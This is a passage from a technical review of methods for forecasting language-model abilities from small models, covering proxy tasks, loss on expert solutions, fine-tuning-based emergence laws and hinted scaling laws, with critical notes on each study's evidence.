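The first row has the most encouraging numbers. At that stage the annealed and ordinary runs have identical scores, which produces three ties that the count treats as errors. For the larger model, the proxies therefore got all 12 other pairs right after 14% of training. However, these 12 comparisons depend on a single ordering of three text selections, which random guessing would get right one time in six.

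The perfect score in the last row is more fragile. Two of its 15 pairs are right by 0.03 and 0.05 points.

The best text selection also changed with model size. On T-Eval, the varied text was best at 1.8 billion parameters and the filtered text at 7 billion. The proxies correctly predicted the best text at both sizes, but only because Zhang and colleagues tested them on models of each size. A developer who tested the proxies only on the small models would have chosen the second-best text for the large one.

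The paper also reports results with each part of the method removed. Leaving out the robustness scores raised the number of reversed pairs on T-Eval from 0 to 4 at the smaller size. This result relies on ratios that don't follow from the data, so it is weaker evidence for the robustness test than it appears. With a plain sigmoid, the corrected ratios would make the full method almost identical to the version without robustness scores.

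*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that proxies can beat perplexity. The researchers made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and predicted which model in each pair would do better after fine-tuning, which gave 1,225 comparisons for each of three kinds of task. Perplexity was wrong on 62% to 67% of pairs, worse than chance, partly because some variants had been trained to fill gaps in text, while perplexity measured how well they predicted the next token. The best single proxy for each kind of task was wrong on 23% to 30% of pairs, and a classifier that combined five indicators was wrong on about 25% of pairs of models it hadn't seen.

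The best proxy was sometimes a different task from the target. Before fine-tuning, models' scores on answering questions from memory predicted which model would be better at this after fine-tuning only 47% of the time. Their scores on answering questions with retrieved documents predicted this 70% of the time.

### What past test records can predict

In their first step, Zhang and colleagues assume that a table of old results, with models as rows and tasks as columns, can help predict new ones. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, tested this assumption on 56,143 results from BIG-Bench, covering 313 tasks and six model families. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the name of the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

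When they hid results at random, the network's predictions had an R² of 0.95, where

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true score, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average score. The typical error was 5 percentage points. Ye and colleagues then made the test harder by hiding every result for certain families on certain tasks, so the network had trained on each family and each task, but never on that pairing. R² fell to 0.86.

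Much of that accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are easy. A baseline that only adds the model's average to the task's average gets 0.71 on the random test and 0.62 on the harder one. For choosing between models, their order within each task matters more. On the harder test, the Kendall correlation between the predicted and true order was 0.42 for the network and 0.37 for the baseline, so the network's extra information helped very little.

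Emergent abilities weren't much harder to predict than others on the random test, with an R² of 0.94. One arithmetic task with an abrupt jump was among the five most predictable, probably because the network's training data included the same jump in other model families or with other numbers of examples. On unseen combinations, the network sometimes predicted jumps that didn't happen. When Ye and colleagues hid every result for the largest PaLM model, R² fell to 0.15 and the typical error rose to 27 points. Past results are therefore much more useful for estimating missing scores of models already tested on other tasks than for predicting the scores of a new model larger than the rest of its family.

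### What makes a good proxy

A proxy needs to correlate with the target after controlling for general ability, and across models similar to those in the forecast. It also needs to be easy enough for small models to score clearly above chance. Most of the six tool-use proxies were too hard for this.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea behind the robustness test better than Zhang and colleagues' own data do. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores of 25 models trained on different text, divided by their average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as billion-parameter models did. Neither signal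 nor noise alone predicted this agreement well. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training runs.

Some developers also check that a proxy ranks models consistently during training. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests for Finnish models, averages the Kendall correlation between model rankings at consecutive checkpoints. This can miss a slow drift, in which consecutive rankings are similar but the last differs greatly from the first. *FineWeb2* (2025), which prepared training text in many languages, requires scores to rise steadily and be clearly distinguishable from noise. Its developers also measured ranking consistency but found no reliable threshold for it.

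Proxies should also differ from one another. Ye and colleagues searched for small sets of BIG-Bench tasks that could predict a new model family's scores on the rest. Sixteen tasks chosen at random predicted these scores as well as the 24 in BIG-Bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult tasks, and sets chosen to cover different kinds of task did better. So a set of six proxies probably has too little variety if three of them test whether one sentence follows from another. A forecaster can also build proxies from the target task itself. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns records of successful agents into multiple-choice questions.

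Even a set of proxies that met all these conditions would only rank training recipes. It would do little to predict when an ability will appear, as the 2026 results show. Among the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points on the proxies and 2.0 points on T-Eval. The same recipe at 7 billion parameters scored 3.75 points higher on the proxies. A straight line through the small models' results would therefore predict a T-Eval score of about 29, but the actual score was 58.8.

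Calculating the weights also requires some models that can already use tools, because scores on other tasks can't be correlated with tool use until some models succeed at it. For an ability that no existing model has, a forecaster would have to guess which tasks are related to it.

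## Scoring small models on expert solutions, token by token

A forecaster can keep the target task, rather than pick a related one, by scoring small models on an expert's solution. A model that can't find a solution may still give each step a high probability when given the problem and all the earlier steps. One pass over a solution of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 probabilities, while an ordinary test gives a single pass or fail. The pass also takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. The calculation is similar to the log-likelihood of an answer, but it includes the expert's reasoning and can weight some tokens more than others.

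### Loss on an expert's reasoning

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) showed that a small model's accuracy can be misleading. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, larger models' accuracy rose steadily during training, while a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and tended to fall. The small model's loss on the reference answers was smoother than its accuracy on MATH500, but just as noisy on some other benchmarks. Koh and colleagues think the loss is noisy when the reference answers look unlike ordinary training text. When they replaced those answers with reasoning written by a leading model, the small model's average loss fell by 75% across five benchmarks.

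Their method, rBridge, also weights each token by the expert model's confidence in it:

score of a token = −log p × w

Here p is the small model's probability for the token, and w is a weight based on the expert's probability. The two models may split text into different tokens, so rBridge gives each letter the expert's probability for the token containing it, then averages over the letters in the small model's token. It then rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1. If the expert gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. The weighting is meant to discount formatting and style.

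Koh and colleagues compared a one-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They fitted curves from the small model's score to the large model's accuracy on four-fifths of the points and predicted the rest. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Score for the small model | 13 billion | 13 billion, fine-tuned | 32 billion |
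|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.7 | 4.4 | 19.8 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Loss on the expert's reasoning | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| rBridge | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.48 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the choice of text rather than the token weights. Confidence may be a poor guide to a token's importance, since an expert model assigns high probability to the second half of a word and lower probability where a solution could go several ways.

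The test is also easier than it looks, because the large models had already been through the whole range of training and most of the held-out points probably lie between points used for the fit. Any score that changes steadily during training would do fairly well, and the comparison left out the simplest such score, the number of training tokens.

A harder test was to fit the curves for a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset and apply them to another, using only the small model's score on the second dataset as input. The predictions were within 1.5 points on four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the forecast was 54.3% and the true score was 44.6%. The predicted order of the two datasets was also correct on all five benchmarks, but two of those successes mean little. On MATH500, the large models scored 2.8% and 3.6%, a difference of four problems. On MMLU Pro, where most questions have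 ten choices, both scored about 10%, which is what guessing would give.

### Eighty scores from one pass

Patel and colleagues need only the expert's text and not its probabilities, so the expert can be a person or a model that outsiders can't inspect. They take ten measures at each token:

- whether the expert's token is among the model's top 1, 2, 3 or 5 choices (four measures, called top-k agreement)
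- the loss
- the rank of the expert's token, where 1 is the model's first choice
- 1 divided by that rank
- entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability
- the model's highest probability minus the probability of the expert's token
- the model's highest probability when its first choice differs from the expert's, and 0 otherwise

They average each measure in eight ways. One treats all tokens equally. The others weight a token by p, by 1 − p, by the entropy, by 1 minus the entropy, by how common the token is in all the expert solutions, by 1 minus that frequency, or by how close its loss is to the average. Ten measures and eight weightings make 80 scores, each of the form

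score = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

where mₜ is the measure at token t and wₜ is its weight. The sum covers only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using all of it.

Suppose an expert's solution contains the words "divide by 3", and each word is a token:

| Expert's token | Model's probability | Rank | In the top 2? | Share of all expert tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| divide | 0.2 | 3 | no | 0.01% |
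| by | 0.9 | 1 | yes | 1% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 | yes | 0.5% |

The average rank with equal weights is (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2. Top-2 agreement weighted by frequency is (1 + 0.5)/(0.01 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.99, because the one token outside the model's top 2 is rare and has a weight of only 0.01.

Top-2 agreement is 0.667 with equal weights and 0.665 when each token is weighted by 1 minus its frequency. Patel and colleagues describe the second weighting as a way to emphasise rare tokens, but even a token that makes up 5% of the text would get a weight of 0.95. Unless they rescaled the frequencies, which their definition doesn't mention, this is almost the same as equal weighting.

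Top-k agreement and loss can rank models differently. Suppose one model prefers the right one of two tokens 80% of the time and always gives its preference a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.50. Another model is right 85% of the time but gives its preference a probability of 0.99, so each mistake adds much more to its loss, which averages 0.70. The second model is therefore better by top-1 agreement but worse by loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and finds that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has also risen enough.

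### Ranking reasoning models

In their first experiment, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The six tests covered competition maths, competitive programming, graduate-level science and professional knowledge. Three open models wrote the expert solutions, and Patel and colleagues did not filter out the wrong ones.

They learned how to combine the 80 scores from the results of about 11 of the models on four of the tests. They then ranked all 18 models on the other two, and repeated this for every choice of two tests. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true results:

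| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single score on the known tests | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three scores | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The expert text alone can't explain this improvement. On MMLU Pro, plain loss on the expert solutions had a correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy, compared with 0.52 for loss on web text. Koh and colleagues got good results from plain loss on expert reasoning, but their small and large models had the same training data. Patel and colleagues' models differ in data and post-training, which can change a model's confidence as well as its ability.

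The comparison between 0.81 and 0.36 also favours the learned combination, because it was fitted to results on other tests and the web-text loss wasn't. The single score, at 0.54, is a closer match for the web-text loss. A forecaster with results on four tests could also rank the models by their average on those tests, without any expert solutions. Patel and colleagues don't report how well that works. Such a ranking wouldn't help with a model that has no results yet, which is where their method is most useful, but the 0.81 covers models both with and without results.

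The method needs several known tests as well. With only one known test to learn from, the correlation for the combination of three scores fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models had known results.

Other evidence suggests that loss on reasoning text can capture information a test score misses. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examined models fine-tuned on worked examples and then trained with reinforcement learning. A high maths score after fine-tuning was often a misleading predictor of the score after reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k with a large k both predicted the final score better, improving the rank correlation by up to 0.5.

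### Ranking training datasets

Both teams also tested their methods on *DataDecide*, a collection of 1,050 models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on 25 datasets, with three random seeds for each size and dataset. Even among billion-parameter models trained on the same data, scores on most tests could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds, so Magnusson and colleagues averaged the scores of the three large models for each dataset to get the true ranking.

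Magnusson and colleagues judge a method by its decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that it puts in the right order. Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models, which use about 2% of the large model's compute, ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through several model sizes, and none did better for the same compute. In principle, a curve can show that one dataset will overtake another at larger scale, which a ranking at one size can't.

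Koh and colleagues used models of 4 to 98 million parameters and two of the tests, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% and needed 100 to 733 times less compute than five other scores to rank the datasets equally well.

Patel and colleagues used all ten multiple-choice tests in *DataDecide*, with solutions written by a Llama model. Their best score, top-5 agreement weighted by frequency, ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking by test accuracy needed more than a tenth of the large model's compute to do as well, so they report that their method uses 10,000 times less.

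But test accuracy is a weak baseline for models this small. Magnusson and colleagues had already passed 80% on several benchmarks with a ten-thousandth of the compute, by using the probability that models assigned to the correct answer. The 85% also comes from the best of 80 scores, and Patel and colleagues don't describe using separate datasets to choose that score.

The winning score weights tokens by frequency, which gives most of the influence to punctuation and common words. This fits poorly with the idea that small models recognise the important steps of a solution. At 4 million parameters, the score may mostly measure how well a dataset teaches ordinary explanatory prose. That can still be useful for choosing data, but it is less likely to help predict a difficult new ability. When Patel and colleagues used all the results to find the best combination of three scores for ranking reasoning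 models, this score entered with a minus sign.

No score can correct for badly trained small models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares dataset rankings from small and large models, using more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates (which set the size of the adjustments made in training), the correlation between the rankings was near zero or below on many kinds of text. With much smaller learning rates, the overall correlation was above 0.92.

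### Forecasting the rest of a training run

In their third experiment, Patel and colleagues followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B, through pretraining. They fitted curves relating a proxy score to accuracy at checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps, then used the curves to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute.

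The proxy had the smallest error of the three on only five of the tests, but it had the lowest average error because it made fewer large errors. Its largest was 6.9 points, on OpenBookQA, while the loss curve missed by 13.1 on ARC Challenge and the compute curve by 12.9 on CommonsenseQA.

Predicting accuracy from the proxy curves requires first forecasting the proxy score at training step 1.4 million. Patel and colleagues tested proxy-score extrapolation separately, on the harder reasoning tests and over a roughly fourfold increase in compute. The average error was only 3% of the score's range during training. They don't describe a test that combines both forecasts over the 18-fold gap. The compute curve doesn't require a separate forecast, because the number of training steps is known in advance.

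### Text built around a subject

*SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solutions to particular problems with new text about the same subject. One language model lists the concepts behind the questions in a group of benchmarks. A search finds web pages about each concept, and another model discards irrelevant ones. The first model then rewrites the remaining pages as explanations and multiple-choice questions with worked answers. This process produced 86,102 texts in six areas, including knowledge, reasoning and code generation, based on 16 benchmarks.

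For each area, Sun and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve from loss on these texts to average benchmark score, using 14 open base models from several developers. In the knowledge area, the typical error was 2.6 percentage points. It rose to 4.8 with the unrewritten web pages and 8.5 with the benchmark questions and their correct answers. The benchmark questions match the test most closely, but they may have predicted scores worst because loss on them also reflects familiarity with the test's format.

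SuperValid's main addition is a loss that stays comparable when the training data changes. Sun and colleagues trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and raised the share of synthetic text halfway through. The relationship between ordinary validation loss and ability shifted abruptly at the switch, while the relationship between SuperValid loss and ability barely changed. This is useful in practice because developers now often change the data partway through training.

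The errors above are for the models that Sun and colleagues used to fit the curves, so they are weak evidence of how well the curves would predict a new model's performance. The texts also come from the benchmarks being predicted, and the models split text into tokens differently, which affects a loss averaged per token.

### Following a solution and finding one

Every method in this section gives the model the correct earlier steps, which it wouldn't have if it were working alone. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) shows how this can hide a model's inability to solve a task, using a graph in which several paths lead out from a starting point. The model must write down the path that reaches a given goal. Choosing the first step requires looking ahead, but each later point has only one way forward, so a model given the correct first step can fill in the rest without knowing how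 to find the goal.

If a problem has ten possible paths of ten steps each, a model that guesses the first step and copies the rest agrees with the expert on 91% of tokens but solves only 10% of problems. Giving more weight to uncertain tokens would help. But Patel and colleagues score only the last 1,000 tokens of a solution, and in a long solution the expert may have made the hard choices well before then.

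The methods also need a person or model that can already solve the task. When a leading model can, the solutions cost little, and Koh and colleagues paid less than $10 per benchmark. For an ability that no model has yet, people would have to write the solutions.

An expert solution is usually one of several good ones, and a model that would solve the problem another way scores lower. This bias is worse for tasks with many good solutions, and Patel and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or agents. One of their three experts was also a Qwen3 model, and nine of the 18 models they ranked were Qwen3 models or built on them. These nine may have scored well partly because they phrase things as the expert does.

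As with proxy tasks, a good ranking doesn't show when an ability will appear. Suppose top-1 agreement with expert solutions rises from 50% to 60% to 65% as models grow, but none of them solves any problems. A forecaster can extend the trend to 70% for the next model, but can't tell from these numbers whether success begins at 70% or 90%. Koh and colleagues accept that converting their score to accuracy requires at least one training run at the target size.

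## Fine-tuning weak models to bring an ability forward

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a single task. It can bring out an ability in a model that fails completely when given only a prompt, and with more examples it works on even weaker models. Snell and colleagues use this to forecast how good a model must be to start doing the task from a prompt alone. They fine-tune small models on different amounts of task data, find how weak a model can be and still improve with each amount, and extrapolate back to almost no data.

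### A line with a bend

Snell and colleagues measure scale by pretraining loss, and describe a model's score on the task with

Perf = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Perf is the score, L is the model's pretraining loss, and B is the score of a model without the ability, such as 25% on a four-choice test. E is the emergence point, the loss at which the ability appears. The score stays at B while L is above E, then rises by A for each unit that L falls below E. This linear rise is a simplification, chosen because it gives the emergence point a definite position.

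Fine-tuned models follow the same shape, but the bend comes at a higher loss, which means in weaker models. At the same loss, models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about the same after fine-tuning, so checkpoints of one small model can stand in for a whole series. The bend moves with the number of training examples, D, according to what Snell and colleagues call an emergence law:

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

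The constants k and α control how far and how fast the bend moves. C is the emergence point with one example, because log 1 is 0.

Suppose k is 0.01, α is 2, C is 1.8, A is 60 percentage points and B is 25%. A model with a loss of 2.0 would then score:

| Training examples | Emergence point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.38 | 48% |
| 250 | 2.10 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.83 | 25% |

With five examples this model still performs at chance, but the results from larger amounts of data show how the bend shifts as the amount changes. A forecaster would predict that the ability appears without fine-tuning in models with a loss below 1.83.

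### From checkpoints to a forecast

1. Choose checkpoints. For the main tests, Snell and colleagues took six to nine checkpoints per task from the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on the full training set and on random subsets of it, with two samples of each size. For MMLU this made 78 fine-tuned models. The smallest useful subsets often had a few hundred examples.
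3. Fit all the constants together. Putting E(D) into the bent-line formula leaves A, B, k, α and C to fit to the scores. Small subsets get more weight because they are closest to the prompted case. The fit can also include the small models' prompted scores, which show that the ability hasn't appeared yet. This requires another constant, Δ, which raises B for fine-tuned models only, since they learn tricks such as which answer is most common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common training answer scores 2.6%.
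4. Extrapolate to D₀, the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was between five and seven. Treating an example in a prompt like a training example is a convention, but the forecasts barely changed when D₀ was 1 or twice the usual number.
5. Estimate the uncertainty. Snell and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of constants with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples well-fitting sets more often, and took the middle 90% of the resulting emergence points.

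### Tests on four benchmarks

When prompted, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four tasks, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models improved on these tasks by the end of training. Snell and colleagues found the true emergence point by fitting a bent line to the prompted scores of all three sizes. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) of that point. They removed the latest checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The range below is the training compute of the first model with the ability, divided by that of the most heavily trained checkpoint in the earliest successful fit.

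| Task | Forecast loss | True loss | 90% interval | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9× |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9× |

All four forecasts fell within the 0.1-nat margin for success, with errors of 0.003 to 0.064 nats, but that margin is generous. Among Meta's LLaMA 2 models, it equals the difference in loss between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models, or about 2.6 times the compute. The equivalent amount of compute will differ for OpenLLaMA, but the margin is probably similar in size to the shorter ranges in the table. Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their law only with one another, not with a simple guess such as placing the emergence point slightly beyond the best small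 model.

The uncertainty intervals are too narrow. Two of the four miss the true value, and on GSM8K the best single forecast falls just outside its interval. The CoLA miss is worse for safety, because the ability appeared in weaker models than the interval covered. The width also depends on a sampling setting that Snell and colleagues tuned to keep the method stable. A different method, which refits the law to random resamples of the data, missed on the same two tasks.

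The ranges are fragile too. On GSM8K, the fit succeeded without the last two checkpoints, narrowly failed without the last three, and succeeded again without the last four. Snell and colleagues count the earliest success, which gives a range of 3.9×. Stopping at the first failure would have given about 1.3×. On CommonsenseQA, removing just the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The choice of training examples also mattered. When the fit used only one of the two random samples at each size, the CommonsenseQA error was 0.035 nats with one sample and 1.557 with the other.

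### Comparing datasets and forecasting a harder task

Snell and colleagues also tested whether the law could help choose between two sets of pretraining text. They compared the two versions of OpenLLaMA, which differ mainly in their training data. Losses on different training data aren't comparable, so they measured both series by loss on C4, a separate collection of web text. The law predicted that MMLU ability would appear at a C4 loss of 2.254 in the first version and 2.311 in the second. The true values were 2.226 and 2.318, so it correctly predicted that the second version would improve at a higher loss. This is only one comparison, and a random guess would have a 50% chance of being right. A developer would also need to know how much compute each dataset takes to reach a given C4 loss.

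The other case study used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning these models on subsets of the APPS training problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. They converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Resampling the data widened the interval to between 225 and 830 billion.

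No larger model trained on the same data was available to check the forecast. The conversion to parameters adds further error, because it relies on a three-constant curve fitted to four losses read from a published chart. The interval covers uncertainty in the emergence point but not in that curve. An error of 0.1 nats would count as a success on the other tasks, but here it is two-thirds of the predicted distance.

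### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create it?

If fine-tuning brings out something a model learned in pretraining, the results track pretraining progress, and it makes sense that a better model would eventually need only a prompt. The results may show only how quickly weak models learn the task if fine-tuning teaches the ability from scratch. In that case, extrapolating to stronger models could still work, but there is less reason to trust it on a new kind of task.

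Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or teaches a new one. They found that LoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to a small set of changes, moved the emergence point on MMLU about as far as full fine-tuning did, even in its most restricted form. The point barely moved when they trained a short prefix to place before the prompt, or when they varied the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five. So the model's parameters probably have to change, but not by much. That fits a hidden ability, though a small change could also supply one missing skill.

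On MMLU, the skill that weak models lack may largely be answering multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fitted almost the same bent line to older base models, using the logarithm of compute instead of loss. Fine-tuning on 64,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests lowered the emergence point from 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a factor of 23. Scoring the full text of each answer, as the model ladders did, also made the results smoother without fine-tuning.

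Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results also show that the emergence point depends on a model's pretraining data. For the same compute, base models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. After both groups were fine-tuned on the same task data, the advantage almost disappeared. The researchers infer that the newer models' pretraining data had included more material resembling the tests. An emergence law fitted to older models would therefore predict emergence too late if the next model's pretraining included such material.

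One proposal is to predict performance after fine-tuning rather than before it. On MMLU, a linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation among older models before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Such a forecast estimates what a model can do with task-specific training. That may be more useful for a dangerous ability, since someone could fine-tune the model to misuse it.

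Accuracy alone can't settle whether an ability was already there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same score, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from fine-tuning:

EDL = Σℓᵢ − n·L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If 1,000 examples have an average loss of 1.5 bits just before the model trains on each one, and the finished model averages 1.2 bits on new examples, the model has absorbed 300 bits. Bringing out a hidden ability should take less information than teaching a new one. Learning the answer format can also produce rapid early improvement, which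 a forecaster could mistake for the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, so this evidence doesn't yet establish what happened in the OpenLLaMA experiments.

There is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that this training mainly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already sample. The same may not be true of fine-tuning on worked solutions, because it gives the model new text to learn from.

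### When equal loss doesn't mean equal ability

The emergence law assumes that pretraining loss is all a forecaster needs to know about a model. Snell and colleagues warned that this assumption might fail for models with a different architecture. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models with the same loss had the same capabilities across different architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same.

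A model with lower pretraining loss can perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning, but up to 3% worse at following instructions afterwards. In controlled experiments on smaller models, longer pretraining made models more sensitive to later changes in their parameters. A forecaster who fitted an emergence law to such checkpoints would see fine-tuned scores fall as the pretraining loss improved.

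The effect may be limited to models trained on an extreme number of tokens per parameter. It began at about 2,500 in OLMo, while Snell and colleagues' small model was trained on about 300. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes random differences between training runs, which are a more general problem. Snell and colleagues fitted each OpenLLaMA forecast to checkpoints from a single run, so their intervals don't include this variation.

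### Hints in place of fine-tuning

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) treat the emergence law as one example of a broader method of making a task easier by a controlled amount and extrapolating back to the original. They give the model hints without changing its parameters. A hint can be the first part of a worked solution, or a whole solution with some words hidden. They also tried mixing the model's token scores with those of a stronger model that has the solution in its prompt.

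They fit one formula to all the models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l)·σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

C is compute or, for some model families, the number of parameters, and H is the strength of the hint. F is the score before the ability appears, σ is the sigmoid function, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. The β values are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast without hints.

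Their best test used Delphi, an open series of models built for scaling experiments. With token mixing, a formula fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted the GSM8K accuracy of one trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A curve fitted to the same smaller models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

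This method forecasts a score, which is usually more useful than an emergence point. But the main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero on the original task, so it doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear. The forecasts also needed repeated training runs. Across all the Delphi forecasts with token mixing, the average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over the available seeds, and 10.2 points when they used only the original seed for each compute budget.

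### The need for examples

The emergence law requires a training set. MMLU doesn't have one, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and measured accuracy on its separate validation questions. If no model has an ability yet, people may have to write the training examples themselves, as with the worked solutions that hints require, and a training set can take hundreds or thousands of examples. If the ability is dangerous, the forecaster also has to train models to perform it.

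Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work less well on tasks that combine many skills, as agent tasks do. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the emergence law to SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted curves explained 95% and 99% of the variation in the two models' results. More training data therefore improves these models predictably, but testing the forecast would require comparing it with the prompted score of a larger model.

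## How far ahead forecasts reach, and how they break

A forecast is more useful the further ahead it reaches, but its errors usually grow with distance. The table lists the main forecasts from earlier sections by range, which is the compute of the predicted model divided by that of the largest model used to predict it.

| Forecast | Largest model measured | Model predicted | Range | Error | Clearly came before the result? |
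|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | Undisclosed | GPT-4 | 10,000× | Very small, no figure | Yes |
| Meta, ARC Challenge | 10²² operations, plus older Llama 2 models | Llama 3, 405 billion | 3,800× | Slightly too low | No |
| OpenAI, programming | Undisclosed | GPT-4 | 1,000× | Small except on the easiest group, no figure | Yes |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, hints on GSM8K | 10²⁰ operations | 10²³ operations | 1,000× | 3 points | No |
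| Bhagia and colleagues, model ladder | 1.3 billion | 7 and 13 billion | Over 30× | 0.3 to 11 points | No |
| Patel and colleagues, expert solutions | 7 billion, after 80,000 steps | The same model after 1.4 million steps | 18× | 2.4 points on average | No |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues, loss first | 3 billion | 7 and 13 billion | 5× and 10× | Within 5% and 10% of the score | No |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct from compute | 6 × 10²¹ operations | 4 × 10²² operations | 6.7× | 2.0 points on average | No |
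| Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning | 3 billion | Emergence point in 7 and 13 billion | 1.9× to 4.3× | 0.003 to 0.064 nats | No |
| Hu and colleagues, repeated sampling | 1.5 billion | 2.4 billion | 2.5× | 0.05% to 21% of the score | According to the abstract |

Most of the long-range forecasts of task success concern abilities that weaker models already had. The hint method is an exception, but its row in the table gives the best result from several tests. Snell and colleagues started from models that scored at or near chance, and they write that their forecasts reach much less far than OpenAI's 1,000×. Patel and colleagues leave open whether the curves they fitted along one training run also hold across model sizes.

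Hu and colleagues forecast over such a short range that even a badly wrong slope would cause little error. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time and the forecaster isn't sure whether the slope α in the task scaling law is 0.30 or 0.45. For a model with 1.6 times the parameters, as in their experiment, the forecasts are 7% and 9%. For one with 100 times the parameters, they are 47% and 69%.

### How a curve can bend

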